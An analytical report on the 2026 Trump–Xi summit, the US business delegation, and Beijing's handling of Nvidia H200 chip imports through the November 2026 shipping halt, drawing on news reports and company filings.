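That evening they attended Xi's state dinner. Kelly Ortberg of Boeing and Larry Culp of GE Aerospace sat with the chairmen of Air China's parent, China National Aviation Holding, and the Chinese state-owned aircraft maker COMAC, according to Yicai Global's *Top Chinese, US Execs Meet at State Dinner as Trump Visits China*.

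The Chinese and American accounts agree on the main events but emphasise different things. The White House said that "several" business leaders joined part of a broader meeting, where the two sides discussed access to the Chinese market and more Chinese investment. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang said that Xi spoke to every executive. Wang presented their visit as evidence that China "remains a hot destination" for American business. In the Chinese accounts, the executives mostly express their commitment to China, and Trump says that they respect and value the country. Xinhua's reports and Wang's briefing mention neither AI chips nor any request by a particular company.

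The executives disclosed very little. Asked how the meetings had gone, Tim Cook gave a thumbs-up, Huang said they "went excellent" and Musk said he wanted to accomplish "many good things" in China, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026). Reuters repeatedly asked Huang about progress on the H200, and on 15 May he replied, "I love China, had a great time" (*Most powerful US CEOs don't have much to show*, a Reuters report carried by RTÉ).

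### What the technology companies wanted

The table shows what each technology company, and Illumina, had at stake. The figures for Apple and Tesla come from CGTN. Many of the other details come from the AI-generated digest of Caixin's *What’s at Stake for the U.S. Executives on Trump’s China Trip* (2026), a weaker source than the article itself. Most of the companies did not publish a list of requests, so some aims are inferred from their disputes and plans.

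| Company | Business in China | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Once about 90 percent of the Chinese market for its AI chips; zero by April 2026, according to Huang | From Beijing, approval for customers to buy the H200; from Washington, continued licences |
| Apple | $20.5 billion of revenue in Greater China in one quarter, or 18.4 percent of its total; most of its manufacturing | From Beijing, fewer disputes over App Store fees; from Washington, low tariffs on iPhones |
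| Tesla and SpaceX | Shanghai factory responsible for nearly 60 percent of Tesla's deliveries in early 2026 | From Beijing, permission for fully autonomous driving; from Chinese solar manufacturers, help with a large solar project in the United States |
| Micron | Memory chips; China's share of its revenue fell from 14 percent in 2023 to 7.1 percent in 2025 | From Beijing, a way back into data centres after a 2023 ban on sales to operators of critical infrastructure |
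| Qualcomm | Phone chips and patent licences | More sales of chips for cars and connected devices |
| Meta | Advertising by Chinese companies that sell abroad | From Beijing, a way out of the order to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up |
| Coherent | Lasers and optical parts | Wider access to the market |
| Illumina | DNA sequencers | From Beijing, an end to the remaining restrictions on its sales |

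Cisco told investors on 13 May that its orders from Asia-Pacific, Japan and China had grown 25 percent in a year, but it did not give a separate figure for China.

Apple has needed favours from both governments. During Trump's first term, Cook persuaded him to exempt the iPhone from tariffs. Chapman (2026), in *Elon Musk, Tim Cook and Larry Fink expected to join Trump’s entourage*, reports that Cook had a harder time in the second. Apple moved production of iPhones for American buyers to India and promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Trump granted some exemptions. In China, the company faced legal complaints about its commission on app sales and changed its rates in March 2026 after talking to regulators.

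Powell McCormick's company, Meta, had a more recent problem. On 27 April, less than three weeks before the summit, Chinese regulators prohibited its purchase of Manus and ordered it to reverse the deal, which it had already made.

When Trump left Beijing on 15 May, none of these companies had a clear result to announce. Reuters found "little clarity" about what the delegation had gained from the summit and reported no breakthrough on the H200. Some H200s had reached China by August, but the trade stopped again in November.

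Reuters made its assessment early, and some of the executives planned to stay for more meetings. It is unclear what Apple, Tesla, Micron, Qualcomm, Meta, Coherent and Illumina gained in China during the rest of 2026. It would be hard to credit the trip for any approval that came months later, because most of the companies were already negotiating with Chinese officials through their own staff.

### The Boeing order

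Boeing did better than the technology companies, but not as well as it had hoped. China had not placed a major Boeing order since Trump's visit in 2017, when it bought 300 aircraft worth $37 billion. Since then, the trade war, the pandemic and safety problems with the 737 Max had hurt the company. Its European rival Airbus held 55 percent of the Chinese market by 2025.

Trump told Fox News on 14 May that China had agreed to buy 200 Boeing jets, fewer than the 500 the industry had expected and the 300 ordered in 2017. The commitment was only verbal at that point. At his briefing the next day, Wang discussed farm products, tariff cuts and new boards for trade and investment, but did not mention Boeing. He said the two sides were still working out the details of their economic agreements.

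The promises made during the 2017 visit are a reason for caution. Companies and officials announced deals and memorandums worth $250 billion, about a third of which was a plan by the China Energy Investment Corporation to invest nearly $84 billion in West Virginia. That plan fell through as relations worsened.

Even so, Beijing was willing to give Trump aircraft orders but not chip orders. The Chinese government can easily arrange an aircraft order because it owns the country's largest airlines and can choose the number of planes. COMAC makes a competing airliner, the C919, but it cannot yet build enough of them and relies on engines from a joint venture of GE Aerospace. Chinese companies had already sent Nvidia purchase orders for the H200, then told it that they could not complete them. The government only had to let these willing buyers go ahead, but it did not allow them to.

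### Who had leverage over whom

One view at the time was that the executives strengthened Trump's negotiating position. In the Fox News article *China cozies up as Trump touts delegation of richest business heavyweights*, Macias (2026) argued that Xi wanted American investment and that Trump could use access to it as leverage. She wrote that if Beijing was still courting these companies, Trump could argue that economic pressure was working.

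China wanted to keep the executives' companies in the country. It gave the executives time with both Xi and Li, and Tesla and Apple support a great deal of Chinese manufacturing. But Trump could have used this as leverage only if he could credibly threaten to pull the companies out, and the executives were in Beijing because they wanted to sell more in China. The outcome also does not suggest that China was under much pressure. Xi repeated a familiar promise to open the market, Boeing received a smaller order than expected, and the decisions that mattered most to Nvidia, Meta and Micron did not visibly change.

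Feng Chucheng of Hutong Research, a consultancy in Beijing, objected to judging the summit by its deals. He told Reuters that China's priority was a "floor" under the relationship and guardrails against escalation. That is fair for the summit as a whole, but Trump had said that opening the market would be his first request, so it is reasonable to ask how much progress he made on it.

The opposite view is that the companies' dependence gave Beijing leverage over Washington. China clearly had leverage over the companies themselves. It had blocked Meta's purchase and banned some sales of Micron's chips, and it could disrupt more than half of Tesla's deliveries. Wong and colleagues reported that some of the executives wanted to avoid becoming a "geopolitical football".

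China put Illumina on a list of "unreliable" companies in February 2025 and barred it from exporting sequencers to China the following month. Beijing eased the restrictions on 5 November, six days after Trump and Xi agreed their truce in Busan. The timing suggests that Beijing had already used the restrictions to bargain with Washington.

It is harder to show that such pressure changed American policy. The H200 licences, which look like the best example, are better evidence of Nvidia's influence in Washington than of Beijing's. Trump reversed a long-standing restriction after Huang lobbied him, but China had not made Nvidia's business there conditional on getting the H200, and it held up purchases when the United States offered the chip. Trump also kept the ban on Blackwell, which Nvidia would have liked to sell. China put much more direct pressure on the United States in 2025 by restricting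 rare earths, which it could do without American executives.

Beijing's advantage was therefore mostly over the companies, because they needed its permission and it could refuse or delay with little immediate harm to itself. Trump's leverage came from tariffs and export controls rather than from the executives he brought. Han Shen Lin of The Asia Group, a US consultancy, warned that if China gave Trump too few "wins", he might hand the relationship with China to the more hawkish members of his administration. That risk could give Beijing a reason to offer an aircraft order even if the executives had stayed at home.

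When Xi visited Washington in September, he brought his top economic officials but, unlike Trump, left his country's business leaders at home. Many American executives attended the state dinner, according to CNA's *What corporate China's absence from Trump-Xi state banquet says* (2026). The Star's *Xi-Trump summit drew Chinese CEOs* (2026) reported that only 19 of the 134 guests belonged to the Chinese delegation. This fits the idea that American companies were the keener side, but Chinese executives also had less to gain from appearing publicly in Washington, where several of their companies were on the Pentagon's list. Even at the May dinner in Beijing, the hosts had left out some of China's most prominent business leaders, according to The Wire China's *The Chinese Companies That Made the Trump-Xi Dinner Cut* (2026).

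## Why China did not approve the purchases

On 15 May 2026, flying home from Beijing on Air Force One, Trump said China had not approved the H200 purchases "because they chose not to. They want to try and develop their own." According to the transcript from Senate Democrats, when a reporter asked whether the chip had come up in the talks, Trump first said it had not. He then said that Nvidia has much better chips but that China needs this one, and changed his answer: "And so yeah, it came up." He ended by saying, "I think something could happen on that."

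Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, had played down the subject in a television interview earlier that day. "We did not talk about chip export controls at the meeting," he said, calling the purchases a "sovereign decision" for China (Taipei Times, 2026). He also said the Chinese were "very committed to domestic production" and sometimes saw American technology as a threat to their own growth. *China Holds Back Nvidia AI Chip Purchases Despite Trump-Xi Summit* (World Trade Scanner, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the H200 "could be helpful to them in the long run".

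Greer's and Trump's accounts could both be true. The H200 purchases were awaiting Chinese approval, which is separate from American export controls. Greer was also describing one formal meeting, while Trump and Xi spent nearly nine hours together, some of it in private. But the chip can't have been a priority for either side. Even Huang said he did not raise it with Chinese officials, according to World Trade Scanner's *US No to Nvidia H200 Chip for China*.

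On 22 April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given senators the same explanation as Trump. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand* (2026) reports him saying that China's cloud companies wanted the chips but the central government had not let them buy any, because it was "trying to keep their investment focused on their own domestic industry." He had told a House hearing much the same in late February, Tom's Hardware reported.

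These are American accounts of Chinese motives, and the three men had reasons to prefer the explanation that China is protecting its own industry. If that is why China is turning the chips down, the US licence terms are not to blame for the delay, and senators who dislike the sales have less to worry about.

### What Chinese officials said

Chinese officials did not confirm the explanation or offer another. On 15 May a New York Times reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, whether the two leaders had discussed export controls on American semiconductors. Guo replied that China had made its "principled position" clear "on multiple occasions", and did not restate it (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*, 2026). His colleague Mao Ning had given almost the same answer on 15 January to a question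 about the H200 and the 25 percent payment (Xing, *美国政府将批准向中国出售H200人工智能芯片,外交部回应*, 2026). Two days before the summit talks ended, Guo had answered a question that named Nvidia with general remarks about the value of state visits, according to GMT8 Press (2026).

Liu Pengyu, the spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, came closest to giving a reason. In RTÉ's January report *China asks some tech firms to halt Nvidia orders*, he says China is committed to "basing its national development on its own strengths" but is also willing to cooperate with others on supply chains. His statement is consistent with Trump's account, but also with letting in some H200s.

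Not announcing the decision makes it easier for Beijing to reverse. An open ban would also have looked awkward in the week when Xi told American executives that China's door would open wider.

### How Beijing can stop a purchase

Several Chinese government bodies can each stop an H200 order that the United States has approved. The internet company in the earlier example has a US licence to buy the 75,000 chips it wants, but any one of these bodies could still block the purchase.

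Officials can begin by telling the company not to order. Such guidance is often unpublished, but large companies rarely ignore it because they need the government's goodwill for many other things. Beijing had already used this method against weaker Nvidia chips. In the summer of 2025 it sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). That September the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, went further with the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip that can also run AI. It told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the chip and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips.

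A company that still wants the H200 needs permission for that specific purchase. Sources told Reuters that the industry and commerce ministries grant the permission and that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, sets the conditions (*China conditionally approves DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200 chips*, The Standard).

Regulators discussed requiring companies to buy Chinese chips as a condition of importing H200s. In January, they were deciding how many a company would have to buy for each imported chip, Capital Brief reported. Beijing did not publish a ratio, but if it were one to one, a company importing 75,000 H200s would also have to buy 75,000 Chinese chips, and ten such companies would need 750,000. If Chinese factories could not make that many, the requirement would also limit imports, without Beijing having to refuse any company.

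The last barrier is customs, where officers can turn away a shipment even if the buyer has paid for it and holds an American licence.

### From January to May 2026

On 3 December 2025, five days before Trump announced the sales, Huang told reporters he was unsure whether China would accept the H200, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025).

By the end of December, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or about $54 billion in total. Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. In the first week of January, the Chinese government asked some of the companies to stop ordering, because it did not want them to stockpile American chips before it decided what to allow. Huang said that week that he did not expect a formal announcement from Beijing and would take purchase orders as the sign of approval.

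The guidance soon became stricter. On 13 January, the week BIS opened its case-by-case review, officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the H200 unless it was necessary. Customs authorities told customs agents that the chip was not permitted to enter China. One source told Reuters that the wording was "so severe that it is basically a ban for now" (*China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, carried by The Standard). Officials gave no reasons and did not say how long the instructions would last. They were discussing exemptions for universities and for research and development.

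Beijing seemed to change course two weeks later. On 28 January, while Huang was visiting China, sources told Reuters that the government had approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (Reuters' *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports, sources say*). The AI developer DeepSeek also received conditional approval. The reported total for the first three companies was higher than the US would allow, as BIS later limited each buyer to 75,000 Nvidia chips, or 225,000 for the three.

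Huang said in Taipei the next day that nobody had told Nvidia about the approval and that he believed China was still finalising the licence. The NDRC had not settled its conditions. According to The Decoder's *China greenlights 400,000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants*, another source told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not using them to place orders.

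For part of the winter, the United States was also delaying the sales. By early February the Commerce Department had finished its analysis, but a national security review involving other departments was still holding up the licences. Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew whether they would get the chips and on what terms, according to the Financial Times report summarised in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department*. BIS granted the first licences later that month.

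On 17 March, Huang announced that Nvidia had licences for "many customers in China" and was restarting production, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Company Firing Up H200 Production for China* (2026). Five weeks later, Lutnick testified that Beijing had not let anyone buy the chips, which seemed to contradict Huang. In a letter made public on 5 May, Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, asked Lutnick to clear this up. *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026), from Coons' office, reports Huang's claim that Nvidia had the necessary approvals from both governments.

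Nvidia had received purchase orders from China, and Huang most likely took them as proof that Beijing had agreed, by the test he had set in January. Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval* reports that companies that had ordered earlier in the year later told Nvidia they could not go ahead. The article gives no date, but if these were the orders behind Huang's announcement, the companies must have withdrawn between mid-March and mid-May.

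It is unclear what the withdrawals cost the buyers. Reuters reported in January that Nvidia was demanding full payment in advance, with no right to cancel. Nvidia denied this, and a spokesperson said it "would never ask customers to pay for products they do not receive", according to All About Industries' *Nvidia As A Pawn in the Chip Dispute*.

By the time Trump landed in Beijing, Chinese companies had pulled back from the purchases on their government's guidance, and pressure was growing within the government to block them or examine them more strictly. The State Council, China's cabinet, had also issued two regulations on supply chain security. One source told Reuters that these had set off a government-wide search for foreign dependencies in critical technology, according to ANI's *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026).

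Trump's "they chose not to" describes the situation in May fairly well, but it leaves out that two Chinese ministries had conditionally approved the purchases in January, when Washington was not ready to deliver. In April, sources told Reuters that disagreements over terms in both countries had held up shipments (The Standard's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*).

### What would separate the explanations

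Trump's explanation is one of four that fit at least some of these events. Beijing may also have feared hidden functions in American chips, doubted that the US government would keep allowing the sales, or withheld approval to get something in return. Several of these motives could apply at once, and different ministries may have had different ones, but the four explanations lead to different predictions.

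| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Building a domestic industry | Approvals come with a duty to buy Chinese chips, and shrink as Chinese output grows |
| Fear of hidden functions | Officials publish a technical finding, or keep the chips from sensitive users however scarce Chinese chips are |
| Doubt about US permission | Approvals follow a lasting American commitment |
| Bargaining | Approvals arrive together with an American concession |

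Records of the NDRC's deliberations would settle the matter faster than any of this, but China does not publish them.

### Building a domestic industry

Besides the statements of American officials, several developments in China support this explanation. Beijing discussed a quota of Chinese chips and steered companies towards Huawei and its smaller rival Cambricon, as it had done when the H20 was on offer. In March 2026 Xi set out a plan to rely more on Chinese technology over the next five years. On 24 April DeepSeek released V4, the first of its models that it said it had optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips.

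One objection is that Huawei did not need the protection, because it seems to have been able to sell nearly every chip it made. The price of its leading chip, the Ascend 950PR, rose about 20 percent on strong demand after DeepSeek's release, according to Moneywise's *Trump's 25% cut on every Nvidia chip sold to China just backfired*. Several hundred thousand imported H200s would have eased the shortage and still left Huawei with customers.

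Most AI engineers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving that work to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Few companies will do it while they can buy Nvidia chips. Once they have moved their software, they can use every later Huawei chip more cheaply, and Huawei learns from the faults they find. A shortage of Nvidia chips therefore helps Huawei in a way that extra sales today would not. It also gives Chinese factories more reason to expand, because they can expect the demand to last.

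MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, wrote in *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* that Beijing was letting a few important developers buy the H200 while steering smaller companies with less urgent needs towards domestic chips. It added that the general uncertainty was helping Chinese chipmakers. Companies unsure whether their H200s will arrive have good reason to buy from Huawei.

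### How good Chinese chips were, and how many there were

Sources disagree about how Chinese chips compare with the H200. World Trade Scanner wrote the week after the summit that Huawei, Cambricon and others were making chips that perform "on par with the H200". Reuters wrote in January that Huawei's products rivalled the H20 but lagged "far behind the H200". A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to make a chip as good for two years.

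The factor of six is probably a comparison with the H20, because it matches the ratio between the two Nvidia chips, so it is a poor measure of Huawei. The two-year gap fits the plans Huawei announced in September 2025. Its Ascend 950 series, due in 2026, was to perform about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, half as many as the H200. The Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027, was to be the first to match the H200. The "on par" claim might be true of some inference work, or of large systems in which Huawei connects more chips to make up for slower ones, but it looks too generous as a comparison of single chips.

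Quantity was the bigger weakness. The most specific official estimate dates back to June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips that year. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited this figure in a letter to Lutnick and compared it with the more than 14 million AI chips that American companies expected to deploy. Chinese companies' orders for H200s alone were ten times Kessler's figure.

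Huawei has grown since. Its revenue from AI chips is projected to be $12 billion in 2026, according to Moneywise. That is less than a quarter of the $54 billion that Chinese companies had wanted to spend on the H200, and about a tenth of the $123 billion that Bernstein Research expected them to spend on AI chips and data centres over the year. Hunnicutt (2026) reported that Chinese factories were still struggling to increase production at the time of the summit.

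Nvidia held about 95 percent of China's market for advanced AI chips before the US tightened its restrictions, but in April 2026 Huang said its share had effectively fallen to zero (TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Approves NVIDIA H200 Sales to 10 Chinese Firms* (2026)). China had provided about 13 percent of the company's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025. On 20 May Nvidia told investors that its outlook for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing in China (MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026)). Huang said the same day that Nvidia had conceded the market to Huawei and other local companies (Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026)).

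Both governments caused the fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. American rules barred Nvidia from selling its best chips there, and Beijing blocked the H20 from about August 2025, when Huang first described the company's share as zero. That figure refers to new sales, and Chinese companies kept using the Nvidia chips they already had, especially for training.

### Developers who wanted the H200

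Beijing's policy was hurting Chinese AI developers. Kevin Xu, who runs the technology hedge fund Interconnected Capital, spent nine days visiting leading start-ups in China around the time of the summit. All of them told him that a lack of compute was their biggest constraint. Hunnicutt reported that many Chinese AI services had been rationing access for months because they did not have enough compute.

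Even Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in an interview that advanced foreign chips could ease the pressure on AI research. Wendy Chang, an analyst at MERICS, called the January approvals "a reality check" for China's chip ambitions, because the top developers still needed Nvidia's chips to keep up.

The shortage did not force Beijing to approve the purchases, partly because Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips without importing them. Many train their models over the internet on chips in data centres abroad. When the start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in early 2026, they disclosed that they were spending several times their revenue on cloud services for training. Renting lets Beijing keep American chips out of Chinese data centres while Chinese developers continue to use them.

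Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai points out that this arrangement is slower, raises the risk of data leaks and leaves companies dependent on foreign operators. The US government could also end it, as some officials in Washington want. McGuire thinks China's smaller AI ambitions may also have eased the pressure on Beijing to allow H200 imports. American technology companies were due to spend about $1 trillion on AI in 2026, roughly eight times as much as their Chinese rivals.

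Protecting domestic industry is the best supported of the four explanations, since it accounts for the quotas, the guidance and the treatment of three Nvidia chips. But Beijing wanted a domestic industry as much in January as in May, so this motive alone cannot explain why the ministries first agreed to 400,000 chips and the government then told companies to hold back.

### Fear of hidden functions

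China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over what it called "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. A back door is a hidden way into a device. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips or turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain back doors.

The worry had some basis. In May 2025, members of Congress had proposed a law that would require exported AI chips to report their location, in order to catch smugglers. Such a bill could reasonably make a foreign government wonder what else the chips could be made to do.

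Every H200 bound for China must first pass through the United States, which gave Beijing a new reason for suspicion. Moneywise, drawing on Reuters, reports unease in China that someone could tamper with the chips on the way. If that were the main objection, cutting the 25 percent payment would not help, but shipping the chips directly from Taiwan might.

Other evidence suggests that Beijing did not consider the H200 dangerous. It has not published a technical finding against the chip. In January it was ready to let ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have the H200, and these companies hold the data of hundreds of millions of Chinese users. A government that believed the chips were dangerous would be unlikely to start with those companies. It would reserve its strongest warnings for government and security work, as Beijing did with the H20 in 2025.

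Security concerns are a more convincing reason to limit where the H200 goes than to refuse it to everyone. They may have become more important in the spring, when the State Council told officials in new regulations to look for foreign dependencies. This would help explain the change after January, but "dependency" covers more than back doors. Even a chip with no hidden functions creates a dependency if only a foreign company can replace it.

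### Doubt that US permission would last

Nvidia's Chinese customers had seen Washington repeatedly tighten its limits since 2022, then reverse itself on the H20 and the H200 in the second half of 2025. A House committee had recently backed a bill that would let Congress block such sales. Greer described the controls as "fluid" and said "they change over time."

Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, which summarises Reuters' report of 14 May, links Beijing's guidance to changes on the American side, though it was unclear what had changed. The licence conditions may have been one such change. They require Chinese buyers to disclose some of their remote customers to the US government, which both the buyers and Beijing would have disliked.

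Doubt about whether the H200 will remain available gives companies a reason to buy quickly and the Chinese government a reason to slow them down. A company that expects Washington to ban the chip next year should buy as many as it can now, because the chips will keep working after a ban. Chinese companies behaved this way when they ordered two million. A government planning for the next decade will worry that its companies are building everything around a product they may not be able to buy again. Beijing's request in January was meant to prevent a rush to buy.

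China's doubts about American reliability are hard to separate from its wish for a domestic chip industry, because they are one of the main reasons it wants one. The two motives could be told apart only if Washington made a commitment that Beijing believed. Whether China then opened its market or kept protecting Huawei would show whether doubt had been the obstacle. The United States has never offered such a commitment, and it is difficult to see how it could, because Congress or the next president could break it.

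### Approval as a bargaining card, and rare earths

Chang suggested that Beijing might be hoping to get better chips than the H200, such as Nvidia's Blackwell, "by playing hard to get". She thought Huang's obvious eagerness to return to China could encourage Beijing to hold out. In January, Reuters' sources had raised the possibility that Beijing was using a bargaining tactic. When the first approvals followed, Semafor's *China approves first batch of Nvidia H200 chip imports* (2026) interpreted them as a sign of warmer relations before Trump's planned visit.

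However, refusing the H200 is a weak threat because it does little harm to the United States and leaves Chinese developers without compute. Nvidia loses sales and the US government loses at most a few billion dollars, but many people in Washington are delighted. McGuire told Reuters that any deal to sell more Nvidia chips to China would mean fewer for American companies and a smaller American lead.

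Rare earths meet that test. American manufacturers need the metals for magnets and motors and have few other suppliers, so China's export restrictions in 2025 helped to get an American export control suspended. The truce reached in Busan that October delayed by a year the "affiliates rule", which would have extended US export restrictions to companies that are at least half owned by firms on a US blacklist. Lutnick told senators in April that the rule was a smart idea but "part of the balance of that full trade agreement". Rhodium Group, a research firm, also called the return of the H20 in July 2025 an "implicit acknowledgement" of China's leverage through raw material licences and competition investigations.

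If Beijing had wanted something in return for approving the H200, the summit was the natural occasion to ask for it. Analysts had expected Chinese officials to complain there about American chip controls, but Greer said the controls did not come up at the main meeting. Asked about rare earths on 15 May, Guo said only that China was committed to stable supply chains. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* put China's rare-earth exports at about half their pre-restriction level and noted that chips and rare earths "did not move together in Beijing."

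Beijing may have been holding out for a later bargain, since the truce had six months to run and Xi was due in Washington in the autumn. Waiting could also make sense even if Beijing had no bargain in mind. Each month without the H200 gave Chinese developers another reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, and China could still accept a better offer from Washington later.

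## What was shipped after the summit, and the halt of November 2026

The first licensed H200s went to China in July 2026, about two months after Trump left Beijing. From late July to late October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products there. At the price Chinese companies had agreed to pay in earlier orders, that is about 89,000 chips, or 15 percent of the H200s that BIS had approved by May. On 17 November, Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping them.

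### The first deliveries

Press reports from the summer and early autumn conflict on whether the chips were being shipped. 정 (2026), in *젠슨 황, 시진핑 방미 만찬 참석⋯中 돌파구 찾나*, an article on a South Korean news site, dates the first small exports to July. It also cites an August Financial Times report that Tencent and ByteDance had each received about 10,000 chips, while the Chinese authorities remained wary of large imports. But on 19 September Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, wrote under a headline ending "no chips shipped" that Chinese customs was still blocking the H200s.

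Stan relied on two older sources. An earlier story on the same site reported that no chips had shipped, and a US trade official had put the number shipped to China and Hong Kong together at "very few" by July.

Nvidia's accounts show that deliveries had begun well before September. In its filing for the three months to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) said it had made "a fraction of the allowed shipments", worth less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue. That revenue was $89.0 billion, so the sales came to less than $890 million.

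The Financial Times count is within this limit. At the earlier order price of about $27,000 each, 20,000 chips would cost $540 million, or 0.6 percent of the quarter's data-centre revenue. Some of the chips may have arrived in August, after the quarter ended.

Nvidia attributed the low volume to Beijing. It wrote that "such sales were restricted by the PRC government" and that it could not sell all the chips it had licences for. This supports Trump's statement after the summit that the obstacle was in China, and it is better evidence than his word because a company that misleads its investors risks penalties under US law.

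In the first half of its financial year, Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 stock and supply orders it no longer expected to need, because demand had weakened. It made its first shipments after that.

### How many chips reached China

The best figure for the following months comes from Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, who was also its interim chief executive when she spoke to analysts on 17 November. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quotes her as saying that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She did not give a number of chips, but the price in the earlier orders allows an estimate:

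- $2.4 billion ÷ $27,000 = about 89,000 chips
- 89,000 ÷ 580,000 approved = about 15 percent

Sales before 26 July could add at most 33,000 chips, which would bring the total to 122,000, or 21 percent of the approved number. The 20,000 chips that the Financial Times reported are about 3 percent of that number, but its count covered two buyers in August.

The revenue figure is reliable, but the price could be too low or too high. "Data-centre products" may include circuit boards and networking equipment as well as chips. If that equipment raised the price to $40,000 per chip, Nvidia would have sold only 60,000 chips that quarter. Nvidia may also have discounted stock it had already written down, in which case it would have sold more. It is fairly safe to say that Nvidia had sold less than a quarter of the approved chips to China when it stopped.

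A separate Reuters report from early November gives a similar result. People familiar with the matter said that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in the preceding months. BIS had allowed such companies to buy up to 75,000 each from Nvidia, so they had received about 13 percent of their limit.

Reaching 89,000 chips would take about nine buyers with 10,000 each. This is possible, since BIS had cleared about ten companies, but "several" usually means fewer than nine, so the true number is more likely to be below 89,000 than above it.

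### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

Reuters also reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Nvidia would have needed a US licence to send them there. If the report is right, the chips had cleared every US check and needed only Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

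The number is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Even before counting any chips that Chinese companies had received, it is higher than the 580,000 H200s that BIS had approved by May, so BIS would have to have approved more since then. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth $16.2 billion, almost seven times what Nvidia reported selling to China in the quarter, so Nvidia cannot have counted most of them as sales to China. It would also have owed up to $4 billion in duty for bringing them through the United States.

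Nvidia or a distributor may still have owned the chips, and some may have been meant for other countries. Reuters' sources may also have been right that there was a large stockpile but wrong about its size. Even a much smaller stockpile would mean Beijing was holding up more chips than it had let in.

### Nvidia's revenue and forecasts

The table compares Nvidia's Hopper sales to China with its total data-centre revenue. The 2025 figure is for the H20. The figures come from Nvidia's filings and its press release of 17 November, except for the last sales figure, which comes from Kress.

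| Quarter ending | Hopper sales to China | Data-centre revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | $39.1 billion | 12 percent |
| 26 April 2026 | none | $75.2 billion | 0 |
| 26 July 2026 | under $0.9 billion | $89.0 billion | under 1 percent |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | $107.6 billion | 2.2 percent |

The H200's best quarter in China brought in about half as much as the H20 had in early 2025, and Nvidia's data-centre business had almost tripled in the meantime. Losing these sales would therefore cost the company little. At the October rate, sales would come to $9.6 billion a year, about a tenth of Huang's $100 billion estimate for the Chinese market.

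On 26 August, Nvidia (2026) predicted revenue of $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2 percent, for the quarter to 25 October, assuming no revenue from sales of data-centre computing products in China. Actual revenue was $115.8 billion, and the $2.4 billion from China made up almost a third of the difference.

Nvidia may therefore leave China out of a forecast only because it cannot predict what Beijing will allow, rather than because it expects to sell nothing there. In November, Kress forecast $130.0 billion in sales for the quarter to January 2027, again excluding China, according to Wraight (2026), in *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn*.

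Nvidia itself paid the 25 percent duty on the chips. It told investors in August that it had been "unable to pass along any of the tariff" to Chinese customers and did not expect to be able to later. On sales of $2.4 billion, the duty would be at most $600 million. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs, across all its products. If the H200 is typical, a duty on the full price would reduce that to about 50 cents. The chip would still be very profitable, but less so than one sold to an American customer.

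### The meetings in Washington and Shenzhen

Xi's state visit to Washington in September did not visibly change the H200 trade. Huang was due at the White House dinner on 24 September, as he had been at Xi's dinner in May. 정 wrote beforehand that the dinner might help him revive Nvidia's business in China. Six weeks later, Beijing was still withholding approval for large imports.

Nvidia sold more H200s to China in the quarter of the visit than in any other. But deliveries had begun two months before the visit, and Nvidia does not publish monthly sales, so it is impossible to tell whether sales rose after it.

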